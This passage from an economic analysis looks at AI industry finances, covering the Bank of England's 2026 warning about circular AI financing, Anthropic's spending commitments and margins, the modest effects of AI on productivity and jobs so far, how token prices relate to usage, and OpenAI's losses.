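The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

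Long contracts can also pass one company's financial trouble on to others. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It can afford this only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and its suppliers are counting on the money. If Anthropic fell far short, a data-centre company might be unable to repay its own lenders, who may know little about Anthropic's business.

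The Bank did not predict this. It said that AI investment had supported global growth and that Britain's financial system had been resilient. Shares in the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, had lost more than $4 trillion in the week before the report, then partly recovered, with little effect on other markets. The Bank is concerned that lower expectations of AI revenue could do more damage as more lenders become involved. It expects the industry to need even more financing in 2027.

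### Productivity of whole economies

Todd wrote in October that AI had so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. He is enthusiastic about AI's progress, so he has little reason to play down its effects.

The Bank's remark about growth doesn't contradict him, because it concerns investment. A new data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if no customer ever uses it. It raises productivity only if people later use it to produce more per hour. If a French data centre contains imported American chips, national accounts subtract the imports, so the project adds much less to France's GDP than it costs.

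According to the Bank, the AI industry borrows so much that it may also be helping to push up interest rates around the world. A French bakery could pay slightly more for a loan to buy a new oven because of borrowing for data centres in Texas.

A rough calculation suggests why national statistics might not show a productivity gain yet. About a third of US employees use AI at least a few times a week. If each saved 3% of their working time, as Danish chatbot users reported in an earlier study, and used all of it productively, US output per hour would rise by about 1%. Over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to separate from ordinary changes in the economy. Agents may save far more time than chatbots, but fewer people use them regularly.

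Employment has also changed less than companies predicted. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, less than half the share that had predicted it. Now 39% expect a reduction in the next twelve months, but the earlier overestimate makes this forecast weak evidence of coming job losses. The forecast also doesn't support Bezos's prediction at the fair of a labour shortage, which would require companies to hire more people.

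### Lower prices and higher bills

LeCun warned at VivaTech that a bubble would burst unless AI companies raised prices or cut costs. Prices have been falling, so the companies need their costs to fall faster.

Anthropic said price cuts on new models and discounts for particular customers had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second. Its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion because customers used its models much more. Most of that revenue comes from charges for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so a customer's bill depends on both the price and how much they use.

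Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* estimates that each 10% fall in token prices raises use by 12% to 18%. A customer who was spending $1,000 would then spend between $1,008 and $1,062. If each further 10% fall had the same effect, a 50% price cut would raise total spending by between 5% and 49%. The estimate may overstate the effect of price, since people would probably have used more tokens anyway as models improved. Exponential View also reports that agents use 1,200 times as much computing power as chat, so a company that moves from chatbots to agents can easily pay more even after a price cut.

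The software company that doubled its pull requests increased its spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of only 1.7 in those months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about twelvefold. This overstates the rise in total AI spending, because developers were also switching from Cursor, a competing tool whose cost the figures leave out.

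The higher bill may still be worthwhile. If a developer costs the company $12,000 a month, $856 adds about 7%. The company benefits if developers finish at least 7% more useful work, after subtracting any extra time spent on review. That seems likely at a company with such large gains, though perhaps not at one whose developers mostly maintain old code.

Other companies have started to limit their use of AI. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including tokens, had constrained how much their organisation used. Even so, 60% expected to invest more in the coming year. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, writes that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

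This growth in use helps sellers only if they earn something on each additional token. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic spent 81 cents for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 85 cents in the third. Its costs therefore did not fall as fast as prices, at least during the third quarter. The company expects to do better as cheaper long-term computing capacity replaces its short-term contracts.

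LeCun's warning applies much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic would have avoided its third-quarter operating loss if its $5 billion of short-term computing had cost about 12% less. To avoid a loss, OpenAI would have had to cut all its costs by more than half, or more than double its revenue without spending more. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".
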